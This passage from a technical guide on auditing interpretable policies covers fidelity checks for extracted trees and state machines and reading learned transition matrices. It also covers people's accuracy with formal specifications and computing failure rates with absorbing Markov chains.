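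## Checking that the readable model matches the policy

A state machine or tree can look sensible and still misdescribe the policy it came from. The simplest check is to compare its actions with the policy's. A stronger check is to run the readable model in the policy's place, and the strongest is to change the readable model and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

### Comparing actions

The usual measure of fidelity is the share of situations in which the model and the policy choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026), which describes a method for explaining game-playing policies, writes it as

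$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{model}}(s) = \pi_{\text{policy}}(s)\}$$

where $S$ is the set of test situations and the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The result depends heavily on which situations are in $S$. They should not be the ones used to fit the model, because a large tree can memorise those. Situations from new runs of the policy show how well the model describes the policy's normal behaviour. An auditor who wants to predict whole runs also needs situations that the model itself reaches, since its errors can lead it to situations the policy doesn't visit.

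To measure agreement in the situations the readable model reaches, an auditor can run that model and look up the network's action at each step, as VIPER does. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits its trees to situations from both the network's runs and the trees' own runs, and a test should also use both. The method in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) can work from a fixed set of recorded runs. This helps when the network is hard to query, but the recordings can't show what the network would do in situations that only the readable model reaches.

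A high percentage can also be misleading. If a network brakes in 1% of situations, a model that always outputs "drive on" has a fidelity of 99% but misses every braking decision. An auditor should therefore calculate agreement separately for each action and compare the total with the score of a rule that always picks the same action. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a network that switches connections in a simulated power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action, out of 219 possible actions, in 78.3% of test states. However, one branch near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and leads to a single action, so a rule that always chose this action might score nearly as well.

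Counting matches doesn't suit a policy that chooses at random. If a policy accelerates with probability 0.75 and coasts with probability 0.25, a perfect copy that makes its own random draws will match it 62.5% of the time, while a cruder model that always accelerates will match it 75%. For such a policy, the auditor should compare the action probabilities instead.

Continuous actions need a different measure, such as $R^2$, because two controllers will rarely output exactly the same number. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) copied a network that sets the output of an offshore wind farm into an additive model, which sums one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, all of which a person can plot. The copy reproduced 61% of the variance in the network's actions ($R^2$ = 0.61). A more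 flexible but unreadable model reached only 0.72, so readability accounts for only part of the mismatch.

### Training a model to agree

Extraction methods such as VIPER try to preserve the network's reward, which can lead them away from its actions. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{score} = \text{return} - \eta\,\big(\pi_{\text{policy}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{model}}(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

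The coefficient $\eta$ sets how heavily the model is penalized for disagreeing with the policy it copies. After each round of training, the method, FIPE, keeps the new model only if it scores better than the old one. FIPE was tested on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where the policies to copy were networks that already played well.

| Extracted model | Agreement, small battle | Wins, small battle | Agreement, large battle | Wins, large battle |
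|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, data set aggregation | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The penalty clearly helped in the small battle. The FIPE tree matched the network far more often than the other trees did, and it also won more.

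In the large battle, agreement is almost useless for predicting performance. It varies by less than three percentage points across the models, while the win rate ranges from 0.7% to 78.8%. The model with the highest agreement won less than a quarter of its battles. Agreement weights every action equally, but some mistakes evidently reduce the chance of winning far more than others. The two most successful models in the large battle are also harder to read than a tree. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, finds the recorded situations most like the current one and copies what the network did there.

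### Running the readable model in the policy's place

A replacement test reveals disagreements like these, which badly hurt performance. VIPER's tree matched about three-quarters of the network's actions in the large battle, but it hardly ever won when it played in the network's place. The rounded Breakout policy that never pressed the fire button failed in the same way, through a rare error with a large effect.

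The test measures only results, though, so a model can pass while acting differently from the policy. Dmitruka and Freivalds ran their controllers through 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks each. The network kept the grid running to the end in 37 episodes, and the tree in 59. A random forest of 100 trees also finished 59, although it agreed with the network in only 63.3% of test states.

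An auditor should treat the tree's better results as evidence that it doesn't match the network, even though a grid operator would be pleased with them. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several causes, one of which is that the network sometimes picks a poor action at random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. An auditor could test this explanation by having the network always take its most probable action.

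The tree and the network also seem to rely mainly on different inputs. The researchers shuffled the values of each input to measure how much each controller relied on it. The network relied most on the load on one power line, and the tree relied most on which busbar a particular element was connected to. Connections affect loads, so shuffling can't separate the two cleanly. Still, someone who read the tree would probably misjudge which inputs the network responds to.

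Good performance can even influence which explanation people see. In a study reported in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning rated their trust in a tree that described a Ms. Pac-Man policy. The researchers chose the tree partly because it played better than the policy. Its better play may justify trusting the tree to play the game, but it isn't evidence that the tree describes the policy correctly.

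### Changing an entry and watching the behaviour

If the readable model controls the policy, changing the model should change the policy's behaviour predictably. Araki and colleagues tested this in 2019 with LVIN and their convolutional baseline on the simulated lunchbox task. Both learned a transition matrix that predicted the next machine state with 100.00% accuracy, but only LVIN used its matrix to plan.

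The original rule was to pack a sandwich or a burger and then a banana. In state S0 the robot has to pick up the sandwich or burger, in S1 it has to drop it into the lunchbox, in S2 it has to pick up the banana, and in S3 it has to drop that too. To put the banana first, the researchers changed these entries:

| State | Robot picks up | Next state, original rule | Next state, banana first |
|---|---|---|---|
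| S0 | Sandwich or burger | S1 | S0 |
| S0 | Banana | S0 | S1 |
| S2 | Sandwich or burger | S2 | S3 |
| S2 | Banana | S3 | S2 |

They also made two smaller edits. Sending the burger back to S0 should make the robot choose only the sandwich, and sending the sandwich back to S0 should make it choose only the burger. For comparison, they trained both networks from scratch on each new rule. Each result comes from 1,000 runs.

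| New rule | Measure | LVIN, edited | Baseline, edited | LVIN, retrained | Baseline, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich only, then banana | Sandwich-to-burger ratio | 1.0 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Burger only, then banana | Burger-to-sandwich ratio | 1.0 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Banana first | Successful runs | 95.00% | 1.10% | 89.80% | 90.60% |

The edited LVIN followed all three new rules. The edited baseline succeeded in only 1.10% of the banana-first runs because it still acted on the old rule. Retraining raised its success rate to 90.60%, so it was able to learn the new rule. The edit failed because it didn't affect the part of the network that plans.

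The ratios make sense only as shares of runs, since a literal sandwich-to-burger ratio of 1.0 would mean equal numbers of each. The baseline's shares, 0.58 and 0.43, add up to about 1, as they would if it ignored both edits and kept choosing the sandwich a little more often than the burger.

The baseline's perfect prediction score was accurate, but it measured only how well the matrix reproduced the machine-state labels, which describe progress through the task, not whether the planner used the matrix. Even before any edits, the driving task gave some evidence that the planner did not rely on the matrix, since 98.60% of the baseline's runs succeeded although its matrix predicted only 87.94% of the next states correctly.

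A replacement test would probably have missed the problem. A planner like LVIN should do about as well with the baseline's matrix as LVIN did with a correct handwritten one, and LVIN's result was about 11 percentage points better than the baseline's. An auditor could easily attribute that difference to movement errors and conclude that the matrix was a fair description of the policy.

An edit tests only the entries it changes, so auditors should test the entries they intend to rely on. A successful edit also doesn't rule out other influences on the behaviour.

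For an extracted model, the auditor has to intervene on the network instead, because editing the copy leaves the network unchanged. In the power-grid example, the auditor could change the busbar reading that the tree relies on and check whether the network's action changes. If the line loads stay the same, the altered input may describe an impossible grid. If the simulator recalculates the loads, they change along with the reading, and either could affect the action. Running both versions of the test would give better evidence than running only one.

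### When only part of the policy is readable

In some policies the readable part influences the behaviour but doesn't determine it. In ENAP, for example, the neural residual network's movement effectively selects the path at a branch in the state machine. Pan and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the machine's stored actions and the correct ones. They interpret a large difference in their strongest peg-insertion policy as a sign that the machine learned a general intention without copying individual runs. For an auditor, a large difference also means that the residual network must supply more of the movement.

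An auditor can test how much the residual network matters at a branch by setting its correction to zero there and rerunning the policy. If the robot takes a different path, the correction had determined which branch it took.

The policy in *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) has a similar division. It controls Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The policy has three or five short programs that a person can read. After each program finishes or reaches 200 actions, a neural network takes the grid and the current program as input and selects which program to run next. Lin and colleagues call the policy "only partially or locally interpretable".

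They also ran the same programs with random switching, which shows how much the score depends on the unreadable part. The maximum score on each task is 1.

| Task | Learned switching | Random switching |
|---|---|---|
| Seesaw | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Up-N-Down | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Farmer | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Inf-DoorKey | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Inf-Harvester | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Two policies with identical programs can therefore behave completely differently, and reading the programs won't tell an auditor which one is running.

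Lin and colleagues make the switching readable by extracting a state machine from the switching network, using the rounding method that Koul and colleagues introduced. The machine for the Farmer task has observation symbols numbered up to 31. Each symbol stands for a group of grid situations, and someone has to work out what the situations in each group have in common. The rounding can also lower performance, so the extracted machine needs its own fidelity checks.

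An auditor who can read only part of a policy can still firmly conclude that it will never do certain things. If none of the programs contains the command to put down a marker, the robot can't put one down, whichever program the switching network selects. ENAP doesn't limit movements in this way, because its residual network can add a correction of any size.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

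If the readable model ran the robot, there would be no need to check that it matches the policy. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models instead. An explanation will sometimes mislead people unless it matches the black box perfectly, in which case the black box is redundant.

The wind-farm study is good recent evidence for replacing the network with a readable controller. The farm's controller can reduce output when the electricity system has a surplus, which lowers the charges the farm pays for departing from its planned production. On six months of data from Belgium, the network cut these charges by 93% compared with no control, the final readable controller by 82%, and a simple price rule of a kind common in industry by 54%. These results come from a simulator that used real measurements.

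Because the model was readable, Bruninx and colleagues could also correct a fault in it. The first additive model raised the planned output whenever the farm had already produced more than scheduled, even if the surplus came only from a bad forecast. Experts couldn't justify this, so the researchers replaced the term with one that responds only when the farm is deliberately holding back power. This and similar changes lowered $R^2$ from 0.61 to 0.57. The revised model is easier to defend as a controller, but it describes the network less accurately. The network itself may well raise planned output after a bad forecast, and an auditor would want to know that.

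Using the readable controller in place of the network cost €0.37 more per installed megawatt in each 15-minute period. For this 370-megawatt farm, that comes to about €4.8 million a year if the six months were typical. Whether the extra cost is worth paying depends on how much harm an unexplained decision could do.

A developer who plans to deploy a readable model may do better by training it directly on the task. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), a short rule for deciding whom to target earned $2.80 per person when optimised directly for profit, against $2.59 when derived from a black box. Each person needs only one decision, so this result may not carry over to a robot whose early actions affect its later situations. A trained network can also help by exploring such situations and producing examples for the readable model to learn from, as it did in the power-grid study.

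The best argument for explaining the network rather than replacing it is that replacement often reduces performance too much or isn't possible. The most successful tree in the large StarCraft battle won 24% of the time, and Liu and colleagues accept that their extracted models can't entirely replace the networks. None of the recent studies that favour replacement uses camera images, which many robot policies depend on. An outside auditor may also be unable to change what the company deploys. The auditor can still use a tree that agrees with the network in 80% of situations to look for possible faults, provided they confirm each one on the network.

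Replacing the policy with a readable model can also introduce new faults. The power-grid tree outlasted the neural network overall, but in one episode it briefly pushed a line to more than 1.2 times its rated load. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend treating the tree as a candidate controller that still needs separate safety checks.

There is a strong case for replacing the network with the readable model when a controller has only a few measured inputs, and a developer who keeps the network should have to show what the extra performance is worth. For a camera-based robot, using the readable model to explain the network is usually the only realistic choice at present, and the auditor should report the model's fidelity alongside any conclusion drawn from it.

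## Reading the learned rules

Once an auditor knows that a transition matrix controls a policy, they can read the policy's rules from the matrix, mostly by looking up entries in a sensible order. This is difficult because some entries are not based on any demonstrations, and experiments show that people often misjudge what a formal rule allows.

### How to read a matrix

1. Start at the initial state and go through its columns one at a time, noting where each proposition leads and with what probability.
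2. Do the same for every state this leads to, until no new states appear.
3. List every combination of state and proposition that leads to the trap state.
4. Note the reward for each state, since two states with the same transitions can still affect the behaviour differently.
5. Run the demonstrations through the state machine, count how often each combination occurs, and mark those that never do.
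6. Write the intended rule as a table of the same kind and compare the two. State numbers are arbitrary, so match states by what leads into and out of them.

The lunchbox task is a good one to practise on. When nearly all the probability in a column belongs to one next state, a reader can write just that state's name, which shrinks the matrix to a small table. This is the intended rule, with G for the goal state and T for the trap state:

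| Current state | Sandwich | Burger | Banana | Drop into lunchbox | Obstacle | Empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | S1 | S1 | S0 | S0 | T | S0 |
| S1 | S1 | S1 | S1 | S2 | T | S1 |
| S2 | S2 | S2 | S3 | S2 | T | S2 |
| S3 | S3 | S3 | S3 | G | T | S3 |

In the matrix that Araki and colleagues learned from unlabelled demonstrations in 2020, the same events move the task forward through the same states.

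The third step of the procedure shows that only obstacles end the task in failure. Picking up the banana first wastes a move, but the rule doesn't forbid it.

The table also has a loophole. Touching the banana in S1 doesn't change the state, and the next drop leads to S2. If the robot swapped the sandwich for the banana on its way to the lunchbox, the machine would still count the first item as packed. A planner that looks for short routes should avoid this detour, but the loophole could matter to someone who reuses the rule on another robot.

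### A wrong rule behind a perfect score

The Bayesian driving model best shows what reading the learned rules adds to testing. Its task is to reach a destination on a 14 × 14 grid while avoiding obstacles, preferring the right lane and waiting at red lights. Araki and colleagues tested it in 1,800 runs and it succeeded in all of them, which puts the failure rate on similar routes below about 0.17% with 95% confidence.

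The matrix, however, contains a different rule from the one the experts followed:

| Event | Intended rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red light in S0 | Go to S2 and wait there | Go to S1, a copy of S0 with a lower reward |
| Green light | Return from S2 to S0 | Makes it possible to reach the goal state |
| Left lane in S0 | Go to S1, which has a lower reward | Substantial weight on S1, which has a lower reward |
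| Destination, no green light so far | Success | No success |

The car waits at red lights because the learned rule gives the destination no value until the car has passed a green light. The intended rule was that driving on too early counts as a failure. Every expert passed a green light before arriving, so the demonstrations fit both rules equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

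Araki and colleagues call this an artifact of the domain and point out that the matrix is still interpretable, if less tidy than the true one. Their point about readability is fair, but an auditor should treat the artifact as a serious fault, because the two rules lead to different behaviour on other roads. The papers report no tests on such roads, so the following predictions are inferences from the matrix.

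On a route without a traffic light, the car could not reach the goal state. The planner works backwards from that state, so driving to the destination would have no value. The car might stay parked, since "do not move" is one of its actions. If there were a light elsewhere on the map, the car might make a detour to pass it.

A route with two lights could be more dangerous. After the first green light, the car has met the condition for reaching its destination, so its original reason for waiting no longer applies. Whether it stops at a second red light depends on the red-light column of its new state. If the training routes had only one light each, the demonstrations provide no evidence about that column.

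More test runs on the original kind of route would reveal neither problem. One run on a road without a light would probably reveal the first, so a tester who thought of it wouldn't need the matrix. Reading the matrix helps by giving the tester a reason to try that road.

### Entries that no demonstration supports

Demonstrations may cover only a small part of a matrix, as in the maze with keys and doors. The agent may not go through a door until it has picked up that door's key. Because the layout fixes the order of the keys, the agent visits only six of the full machine's 33 states, or seven with the trap state, as Araki and colleagues reported in 2019.

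Even those states are only partly covered. Five of the six are working states, each with 11 columns, which makes 55 combinations of state and proposition. An agent that crosses each key and door once encounters only 14 of them. Training fills in the other 41 with values that help reduce the loss, whether or not they match the real rule.

Two entries in the 2019 matrix show the effect. In the initial state, picking up any key other than Key A leads to the trap state, although the real rule places no restriction on picking up keys. In the state where the agent needs Key B, going through Door B without the key leads back to the initial state instead of the trap state. Araki and colleagues found that unexpected values occurred only in columns the model had never observed.

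These errors are harmless in the original maze because the agent can't reach the other keys early. In a maze with Key B in the open near the start, the planner would treat the key as fatal and go around it.

The 2021 model, which had no state labels, learned an even narrower rule. Its matrix contains a single sequence: Key A, Door A, Key D, Door D, Key B, Door B, Key C, Door C and the goal. Araki and colleagues had expected the general rule about keys and doors, but they consider the sequence a valid and easily interpreted set of rules. It is easier to read than the full machine, but it is valid only where the keys and doors come in that order. In a maze without a Door A, the agent would pick up Key A and then make no further progress.

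An auditor should not use unvisited entries to draw conclusions about what the policy has learned. These entries still matter for predicting behaviour, because the planner uses them like any others. Obstacle entries need separate treatment because, in the Bayesian versions, they are based on the experts' detours and a prior.

### Shading that shows certainty

The plots of the learned matrices are also easy to misread. In the 2019 paper, the shade of each tile shows the probability of a transition, from white for 0 to black for 1. The result plots in the 2020 and 2021 papers look almost the same, but their shading shows the model's certainty about each transition. The diagram that introduces the method in the 2021 paper shades probabilities instead.

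The quantity in the later plots is a parameter of the Dirichlet distribution that the model learns for each column. To get the average probability of a transition, a reader has to divide its parameter by the column's total:

$$\text{average probability of next state } i = \frac{\beta_i}{\sum_j \beta_j}$$

Suppose one column has parameters of 9 and 1, and another has 90 and 10. Both give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the second column looks much darker because its larger parameters reflect greater certainty. If all the tiles share one color scale, the 10 in the second column is darker than the 9 in the first, although the 10 represents a probability of 0.1 and the 9 represents 0.9.

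Blank columns are easy to misread too. In the 2021 plot for the maze, most columns of the initial state are blank because their transition probabilities are uncertain. This doesn't mean that those propositions have no effect. Every column has to add up to 1, even a blank one. With four possible next states and a parameter of 0.5 for each, every transition in a blank column has an average probability of 0.25.

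An auditor should ask for the parameters themselves. They give the probabilities needed to calculate, for example, how often a car runs red lights, and they show how much evidence supports each probability. The published plots also omit the goal and trap states as trivial, so an auditor should check that neither has a transition to another state.

### How accurately people read formal rules

The people who found the green-light error had designed the method and knew the intended rule, so other readers may do less well. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, collected 25 papers that claim people can interpret temporal-logic specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

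They then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that adds numerical thresholds and time limits. Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one could lose, or no plan could meet it.

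Participants answered 30 questions each and averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to call specifications valid, so their errors were mostly the dangerous kind. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but they were about equally confident when right and when wrong.

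In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied how researchers and learners misunderstand linear temporal logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed part of that data and found that participants were more accurate on an easier question, whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula, though they had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula.

A follow-up experiment tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, gave each of 55 participants ten pairs of a map and a specification to judge as either valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two first had to draw routes that the specification permitted, either three that won before answering "valid" or one that lost before answering "invalid". Only one of these two groups had software that rejected routes the specification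 didn't allow.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. These figures exclude eight participants who had stopped trying.

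In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly accepted it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the constraints well enough to find winning routes but missed the losing ones.

Neither experiment used transition matrices, which are easier to read than formulas in one respect. Readers can find where a red light leads from S0 with one lookup, while they would have to work through a formula first. But they still have to imagine a situation in which a plausible rule goes wrong, as in the experiments, to work out that a car with the green-light rule will fail on a road without lights. The 100% success rate would probably make readers even more inclined to accept the matrix.

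### Reading clinicians' decisions

People can also use readable policies to audit human experts. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) introduced Interpole in *Explaining by Imitating*. The method learns a model of clinicians' decisions from patient records. They applied it to 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's disease database, with visits every six months. At each visit, the clinician decided whether to order an MRI scan.

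Interpole represents the clinician's belief as three probabilities: that the patient is functioning normally, has mild cognitive impairment or has dementia. Each test result changes this belief $b$ according to a rule that the method learns and that may be biased. Each action $a$ also has a learned point $\mu_a$ among the possible beliefs, and the clinician is most likely to take the action whose point is nearest:

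$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}$$

A larger $\eta$ makes the choice more predictable. Suppose the point for "order a scan" is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the point for "don't order" is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and $\eta$ is 5. A clinician whose belief is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) then orders a scan with a probability of about 89%. With three possible conditions, a reader can plot this in a triangle, with a line separating the two decisions and a path for each patient.

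Hüyük and colleagues used the model to look for questionable decisions. For 6.5% of patients, a late scan immediately made it nearly certain that the patient had deteriorated, which suggests that an earlier scan would have been useful. They also estimate that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary because no result would have changed the modelled belief much. These are leads for a reviewer to follow up, because the model predicts the clinicians' decisions only modestly well. Given one visit with a scan and one without, it ranks them correctly about 60% of the time. A recurrent network did so 61% of the time, so the readable model was nearly as accurate here.

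The same behaviour can support different readings. In one simulation, a doctor underestimated how often a test missed the disease, and declared patients healthy at about 90% confidence. Interpole recovered the 90% threshold. A method that assumed the doctor knew the test's true accuracy reproduced similar behaviour but put the threshold at about 70%.

Of nine clinicians from four countries who reviewed Interpole's output, all preferred its belief paths to a plain history of tests and results, and seven preferred its decision boundaries to a reward function. Seven out of nine is weak evidence, since coin flips would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The survey also measured only preference, which may not match accuracy. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to prefer specifications in English but were no more accurate with them.

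### Reducing reading errors

Keeping a specification short is evidently not enough to make it easy to check, since those Siu and colleagues tested had only 17 to 49 symbols. Defenders of readable models can still argue that auditors need not face material as hard as the experiments used, because a smaller model should be easier to check. Siu and colleagues saw slightly more errors with longer and more deeply nested specifications, although the trend was not significant. However, shrinking a model by merging its states can remove the distinction an auditor is looking for.

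There is less evidence that diagrams help than their popularity suggests. Siu and colleagues presented some specifications as decision trees, and accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with formulas or text. They propose showing example runs beside the rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest using software to find the runs that only just satisfy the specification, because these are likely to include a violation of the user's intent. This seems more promising than a better diagram, since people's main failing was missing the bad cases.

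Training might also help, but judging by the route-drawing experiment, one session probably isn't enough. Both groups of researchers suggest practising finding cases that break a rule, as auditors and lawyers do. One participant in Hurley and colleagues' study did this unprompted, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would allow it. Nobody has yet tested whether teaching this method raises accuracy.

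The strongest reply is that a program can do the exhaustive checking. If the intended rule exists as a state machine, a program can run it alongside the learned one and look for a sequence of events on which they disagree. For the driving model, it should quickly find the case of a car that reaches its destination without passing a light. It would also report many disagreements in entries that no demonstration visited, so the auditor would still need the counts from the fifth step of the reading procedure to tell whether a disagreement comes from misleading demonstrations or missing ones.

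A comparison program can't check whether the intended rule is what people want. It would accept the lunchbox matrix, because the original formula has the same loophole. A person has to judge whether swapping the sandwich for the banana is acceptable. They are more likely to notice the problem if they see a run where the swap happens than if they read the formula.

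## Calculating failure rates from transition probabilities

An auditor can sometimes read a failure rate directly from a transition matrix. In the unsafe driving example from 2019, the red-light column gives the car a 0.9 probability of moving to its waiting state and a 0.1 probability of staying in the initial state, where it keeps driving. Araki and colleagues ran this policy 1,000 times, and the car ignored 9.88% of the red lights. They then changed the 0.9 to 1 and the 0.1 to 0, and the rate over another 1,000 runs was 0.00%.

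The measured rates agree with the entries about as closely as anyone could expect. Araki and colleagues don't report how many lights the car met, but it can't have been exactly 1,000, because 9.88% of 1,000 isn't a whole number. If it was close to 1,000, chance alone could put the measured rate anywhere between about 8% and 12%, and finding no violations after the repair would, on its own, only put the new rate below about 0.3%.

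An entry of 0.1 produces a 10% violation rate only if the planner drives on whenever the machine stays in the initial state and waits whenever it enters the waiting state. The runs support this link between state and action, but they don't show that LVIN can learn a rare bad habit from drivers. The paper introduces the case with "Suppose" and "We model this scenario", and it doesn't clearly say that training on faulty demonstrations produced the 0.1. The researchers may have set it by hand.

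### From one red light to a whole journey

An absorbing Markov chain can give the risk for a whole journey, which may include several red lights or none. The chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities for moving between them. Some of the states, called absorbing, cannot be left. R. C. Cheung used such chains in 1980 to estimate software reliability, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies them to language-model agents.

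Here is an invented example. Each step is a stretch of road that ends either at the destination or at a red light:

| Current state | Driving | Stopped | Goal | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Stopped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of the transition matrix represents a current state, and the probabilities in each row add up to 1. The car meets a red light at the end of 30% of the stretches and runs one in ten of those lights, so the probability of running a red light is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 per stretch.

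The calculation splits the table into two matrices. $Q$ holds the transitions between the two states the car can leave, and $R$ holds the transitions into the two absorbing states:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.27 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.03 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The power $Q^k$ gives the probability that the car is in each state after $k$ steps without having finished. Adding up all the powers gives the average number of visits to each state, known as the fundamental matrix:

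$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.37 & 0.37 \\ 1.37 & 1.37 \end{pmatrix}$$

A car that starts out driving is in the driving state 1.37 times on average, because it returns there after every stop. Multiplying visits by the chance of leaving for each absorbing state gives the final probabilities:

$$B = NR \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.959 & 0.041 \\ 0.959 & 0.041 \end{pmatrix}$$

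The chance of a violation before the goal is therefore about 4.1%. This chain is small enough to check by hand. The car commits its first violation on the first stretch with probability 0.03, after one stop with probability 0.27 × 0.03, after two stops with probability 0.27² × 0.03, and so on. These probabilities sum to 0.03/0.73. For larger chains, software such as PRISM can compute the same probability from a one-line query, as in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025).

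Some policies run for a limited time or have no natural end, and for these the auditor can stop the sum early. The probabilities after at most $d$ steps are

$$B_d = (I - Q^d)\,NR$$

For the car, the chance of a violation within five steps is 4.0%, so almost all the risk comes early in the journey.

The result depends on which states the auditor makes absorbing. In the unsafe matrix from 2019, the 0.1 probability of a red-light violation leads back to the initial state, and the trap entry in that column is 0. Calculating how often the car ends in the trap state would therefore miss every red-light violation. The auditor has to add a violation state and redirect the 0.1 to it. The calculation then gives the probability of at least one violation, because the chain stops at the first.

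Choosing the wrong goal state can cause an even larger error. In logs of the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues found that 94.8% of successful runs reached the "submit" state, but so did 55.7% of failed ones. Only 15.7% of runs succeeded, so about 62% of all runs must have reached "submit". A chain that treated submission as the goal would therefore give a success rate about four times too high.

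### Exact entries and estimated entries

The 0.1 in the driving matrix is exact because the policy uses that number to choose its actions. An auditor who builds a chain from logs of an ordinary neural network can only estimate this probability. If the car ran five of the 50 red lights in the logs, the estimate is again 10%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 3.3% to 21.8%.

To carry this uncertainty through to the journey, write $r$ for the chance of running a red light and keep the 30% chance that a stretch ends at one. Then

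$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{0.3r}{0.7 + 0.3r}$$

| Chance of running each red light | Chance of a violation on the journey |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 4.1% |
| 21.8% | 8.5% |

The journey's risk always rises with $r$, so the ends of the interval for $r$ give the ends of the interval for the risk. Reporting only the 4.1% would hide the fact that the upper end of the risk interval is six times the lower end.

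Real chains have many uncertain entries, and setting them all to their worst values at once gives a safe but usually exaggerated limit on the failure rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes two alternatives. One draws many complete matrices from a Dirichlet distribution based on the counts and calculates the failure rate for each. The other, the bootstrap, draws whole runs at random from the logs, with repeats, to build new data sets, and refits the chain to each. The bootstrap is the better choice if outcomes at red lights on the same journey tend to be alike, because it keeps each journey's red lights together.

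A transition probability gives the policy's failure rate exactly, but only estimates the rate of the drivers it learned from. Suppose LVIN learns from drivers who ran five of 50 lights, and its matrix entry for running a light is 0.1. The policy then has a chance of exactly 10% of running each light, but the drivers' true rate could still be 4% or 20%.

A transition probability may also describe only the demonstrators' behavior, not the robot's. For example, multiplying the probabilities along a path through Baert and colleagues' block-tower automaton gives the chance that a demonstrator would take that path.

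Before relying on a small failure probability, an auditor should also ask for the raw counts. Many methods use Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition so that those missing from the logs don't get a probability of zero. With 50 real observations and seven possible next states, a failure that was never observed gets a probability of 1/57, or 1.8%. Smoothing is a sensible precaution, but a reader could easily mistake that 1.8% for a measured rate.

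### Small entries and large errors

A tiny error in an entry can greatly change the calculated failure rate if the policy stays in one state for a long time. Consider another invented car, whose state an auditor records ten times a second. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.999, reaches its destination with probability 0.0009 and has an accident with probability 0.0001, so it has an accident on 10% of journeys. If the estimate of the accident entry were too high by 0.0001, the calculated rate would be 18%, and if it were too low by the same amount, the rate would be zero. In the red-light example, an error of 0.0001 would change the result by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

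Even a large number of recorded steps can contain little information about accidents. This car leaves its state about once in 1,000 steps, so 10,000 steps contain only about ten events that provide information about accidents. An auditor can show how small this sample is by recording only changes of state.

The problem occurs in practice. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns Markov chains from simulated runs of a household robot and the Apollo driving system. At each step, the driving chains stay in the same state with a probability above 99.9%, while transitions to other states have probabilities below 0.001%. The number of runs needed for a guarantee grows with the square of a factor that measures how strongly a chain amplifies errors. That factor was at most 481 for the household chains but between 10 million and 100 million for the driving chains.

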